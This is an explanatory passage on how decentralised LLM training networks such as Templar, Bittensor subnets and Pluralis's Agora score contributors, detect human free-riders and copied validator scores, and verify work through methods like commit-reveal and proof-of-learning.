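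Anyone with suitable hardware could help train a language model on the Templar subnet without asking permission. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes the subnet's scoring system, Gauntlet, and a run that trained a 1.2-billion-weight model over 20,000 rounds. Every participant can read the others' updates and keep the model, so the main reason to cheat is the payment.

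Gauntlet gives each participant its own sample of text in every round. A validator then picks a few participants, five per round in this run, and measures how much each one's update would improve the model:

$$s(D) = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta - \beta\Delta, D)$$

Here $L(\theta, D)$ is the error of a model with weights $\theta$ on the text $D$, $\Delta$ is the update and $\beta$ is a small step size. The validator calculates $s$ on random text, ranks the five participants, and adjusts their long-term ratings, much as competitive games do. It also calculates $s$ on the participant's assigned text and updates a running figure, $\mu$:

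$$\mu \leftarrow \gamma\mu + (1-\gamma)\,\operatorname{sign}\big(s(D_{\text{assigned}}) - s(D_{\text{random}})\big)$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets how slowly old results fade. A participant's score is $\mu$ times its rating.

The running figure $\mu$ guards against copying because an update should help most on the text it came from. If an honest participant's update does better on its assigned text than on random text in 80% of tests, its $\mu$ averages $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. A copied update comes from someone else's text, so it does better on the copier's assigned text only about half the time, and the copier's $\mu$ averages about zero however good the update is.

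The validator also runs quick checks for late, missing or badly formatted updates, and for participants whose copy of the model has drifted from the shared one. Each failure multiplies $\mu$ by 0.75. A participant that earns a good score and then stops working keeps 24% of its $\mu$ after five failed checks and 6% after ten.

Payments rise with the square of a participant's lead over the lowest scorer. If three participants score 1, 2 and 3, they receive nothing, 20% and 80%. This discourages people from registering under several names. If the lead grows in proportion to computing power, someone who splits their machines evenly between two names earns a quarter as much under each, or half as much in total.

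The published rules still leave gaps. Someone with two registrations could train once on both assigned samples and send the same update twice. Each copy should do better on its assigned text than on random text, and the formula doesn't take into account how much better, so both might pass. A copier with a score of zero also earns something whenever another participant's score is negative, because the rule measures how far each score is above the lowest one.

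### What participants tried

Lidin and colleagues do not report how many participants cheated, but they do report signs of extra effort. The standard program they supplied processed about 400,000 tokens per participant per round. With 15 participants included in each round's average, that comes to 120 billion tokens over the run. During the first half, the model improved faster than a comparison model trained on that amount, probably because participants were using more data than the program required, or had tuned their training, to earn more. Nobody could measure the data directly, so they estimate the total at 100 to 200 billion tokens.

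Learn Bittensor's *τemplar*, a page from the network's own educational site, describes the cheating in general terms. Some participants copied others' updates, and some did good work at first, then switched off their machines while their scores stayed high. One Christmas Day, someone disrupted the whole subnet by sending updates with enormous values, and the developers spent 48 hours repairing it. This was sabotage rather than free-riding, but it exploited the same weakness. Gauntlet scales every update to the same length before averaging, so no participant can dominate the average by sending enormous values.

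The next large run trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, report that at least 70 participants contributed, each with at least eight top-end graphics processors. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, notes that the model matches LLaMA 2, which Facebook released in 2023. Open participation therefore didn't prevent the run from producing a usable model.

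On average, 24.4 participants sent updates in each round of this run, and the validator included 16.9 of them. The difference doesn't show how many participants cheated, because the validator never included more than 20 and the organisers kept a few spare participants to replace any that left. The validator also rejected updates for poor quality or failed checks, and Lidin and colleagues don't say how many it rejected for suspected copying.

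*Checkpoint-One*, a progress report from Covenant AI, the company behind Templar, mentions more ordinary problems. Participants sometimes sent updates late or lost track of the current model, and the company changed the rewards to discourage this. It also shortened the time limit for each round whenever participants found ways to train faster. Shorter rounds save time, but they give participants a reason to hide an improvement, since everyone soon has to match it.

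Payments may also depend more on wealth than on work. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) analyses nearly two years of data from all of Bittensor's active subnets and finds that stake strongly predicted earnings, while performance had only a weak effect. Participants have less reason to work hard on such a subnet, even if its scoring formula is meant to reward performance.

#### When the rewards changed

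The 72-billion-weight run also showed a limit of the rewards. According to *Covenant AI's TGIF Recap* in TAO Daily, a news site devoted to Bittensor, the company believes that high hardware costs left participants little room to improve, so performance levelled off. The company then introduced a contest for better training methods. By its own account, participants "broke" the first version within a day, and it had to launch another.

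According to TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?*, Templar withheld half of its rewards during the run and 95% during the contest. The best participant received the remaining 5% unless the organisers detected cheating, in which case they withheld all rewards. This removed the incentive to register and do nothing, along with most of the incentive to take part.

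In April 2026, Covenant AI left Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported Covenant AI's complaint that co-founder Jacob Steeves still controlled the network. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* reported that Steeves denied having the power to suspend a subnet's payments. Whoever was right, participants had to trust someone to keep paying them.

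The scheme that replaced Templar is a contest in which the model with the lowest error on 10,000 samples earns all the rewards until a better one replaces it, according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* (2026). Nobody can free-ride under this rule, but it gives participants little reason to work together. Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025) write in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* that a similar rule on another subnet encouraged participants to hoard their models.

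### Validators that copied the scores

The best-documented free-riders on Bittensor are validators. Scoring participants properly takes computing power and good software, and validators earn more when their scores agree with the consensus. For each participant, the consensus is roughly the median of all validators' scores, weighted by stake. Scores used to become public as soon as validators submitted them, so a validator could work out the median and submit it instead of doing its own scoring.

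Suppose three honest validators with equal stakes give a participant scores of 0.50, 0.56 and 0.62. The consensus is 0.56, so a copier that submits 0.56 matches it more closely than two of the three who did the work. Because the honest validators differ slightly on every participant, the copier can match the consensus more closely than any of them over many participants.

Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from the network's developers, reports that some validators were copying weights and earning as much as honest validators, or more. The rewards at stake were worth millions of dollars a month. Learn Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, a guide last updated in August 2026, adds that many large copiers used the median strategy and earned more per unit of stake than any single honest validator.

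Opentensor's remedy is a scheme called commit-reveal. A validator publishes a coded fingerprint of its scores, which commits it to them without showing them, and reveals the scores some time later. A copier then has only old scores to copy, and these no longer match the consensus if participants' performance has changed since.

Opentensor tested this by adding a simulated copier, with 5% of the stake, to about two days of real data from 30 subnets. It compared the copier's earnings per unit of stake with the median validator's, for hiding times of up to about a day. A copier could instead hand its stake to an honest validator, who keeps 18% of what that stake earns. Copying is therefore worthwhile as long as it earns more than 82% of what the median validator earns.

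| Copier's earnings compared with the median validator | Effect on the copier | Subnets |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100% | Earns more than most honest validators and attracts other people's stake | 10 |
| 82% to 100% | Loses other people's stake but still does better by copying | 20 |
| Less than 82% | Does better by handing its stake to an honest validator | 0 |

The hiding time needed to bring the copier below the median ranged from 1.2 to 22.8 hours on the 20 subnets where hiding worked. With longer hiding times, new participants wait longer for their scores and may lose their place on the subnet before the scores arrive. On five of the subnets, even a long hiding time left the copier with about 95% of the median validator's earnings. An honest validator there earns more than the copier after expenses only if scoring costs less than about 5% of its earnings.

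*Solving the Free-Rider Problem in Bittensor* (Liu, Yu and Steeves, 2024) proposes an additional measure called liquid alpha, which makes a validator's claim on a participant's future rewards grow faster while the consensus still rates that participant poorly. Validators that spot a good participant early then earn more than copiers, which always act later.

Learn Bittensor's guide describes commit-reveal as making copying impossible, but the same page says it fails when participants' rankings hardly change, because old scores are then nearly as good as new ones. The scheme therefore works best where scores are hardest to predict, and a validator that copies on a subnet with stable rankings may keep earning money indefinitely. The guide advises the people who run subnets to set tasks on which participants must keep improving.

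### Re-running part of the work

A checker can also verify the training itself by repeating some of it, a method Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed in 2021 as proof-of-learning. As Lidin and colleagues describe it, the checker recomputes part of the calculations the participant should have done, which takes much less computation than repeating the whole run. If a participant fakes one training step in ten and the checker re-runs 20 steps chosen at random, the checker has an 88% chance of picking at least one faked step.

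It is hard to decide what counts as a match, because the same training step gives slightly different numbers on different hardware. The checker has to allow a margin, and researchers have since found ways to forge records that fall within it. Verde, a newer system from the company Gensyn, uses refereed delegation instead. Two or more parties do the same job, and if their answers differ, a referee finds the first step where they disagree and repeats only that step. This works as long as at least one party is honest, but the project has to do every job at least twice.

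Quinque and colleagues at the company Macrocosmos designed a check against free-riding for a Bittensor subnet. Each participant trains a few layers of a large model. A validator secretly follows one participant at a time, repeats part of its work and compares the results. Participants earn a fixed amount for each piece of work that passes, and the credit expires after a set time. A participant that works only half the time should earn about half as much, because it cannot tell when a validator is watching. Quinque and colleagues describe their results as preliminary.

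Splitting a model this way creates a new opportunity to cheat, because each participant's results feed into the next one's work. *SENTINEL* (2026) checks the results that participants pass to each other for signs of tampering. In tests with hundreds of simulated or real machines, it detected various attacks and training still converged.

Checking work by re-running it also restricts honest participants. They have to do exactly what the checker expects, so they cannot try a better training method or use more data. Lidin and colleagues raise this objection to proof-of-learning and to Verde, and Quinque and colleagues accept the same restriction in their own design.

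More importantly for consortia, the checker needs the training data. Providing it is easy on Bittensor because the data are public web text and the network assigns them to participants. A validator can therefore catch a participant that uses only 100 of its 20,000 assigned records, which none of the checks in the previous section could do. A hospital cannot give its records to a checker without giving up the main reason for using federated learning.

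### Giving the model to everyone, or to no one

A project that publishes its weights doesn't need to stop people from taking the model, because their use takes nothing from the project. Covenant AI, for example, released the 72-billion-weight model under an open licence, so anyone may use it without contributing. Volunteer projects risk having too few contributors, and projects that pay contributors must also make sure they are paying for real work.

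The company Pluralis takes the opposite approach and tries to prevent any participant from obtaining the whole model. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a public run that trained a model with 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. Over 40 days, 330 contributed machines took part, most with consumer graphics cards on home or office internet connections. The run used its computing power 63% as efficiently as a comparable data centre would have, and the finished model was nearly as good as a reference model trained in the usual way.

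The system divides the model into seven stages, and each machine holds only one. Anyone who wanted to use the finished model would have to do so through the network, which could then charge for access and reward the people who trained it. A central service called the Authorizer checks that each new machine runs the approved software and assigns it to a stage that needs more machines.

A contributor might still collect all seven stages by joining repeatedly. If the Authorizer assigned stages at random, this would take about 18 joins on average. The run recorded 669 joins, so 18 more would hardly stand out, especially if they came from different addresses. Stages collected on different days would not match exactly, because training keeps changing the weights, but a person with enough machines could avoid this by joining with all of them near the end.

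The scrambling method from *Unextractable Protocol Models*, described in the first section, would make such a collection much harder to use. Avraham and colleagues present it as an extension of the basic design. Neither the basic design nor the extension protects the model from the operator. Pluralis's services saved copies of the run as it went along, so the company could probably assemble the full model even if no contributor could.
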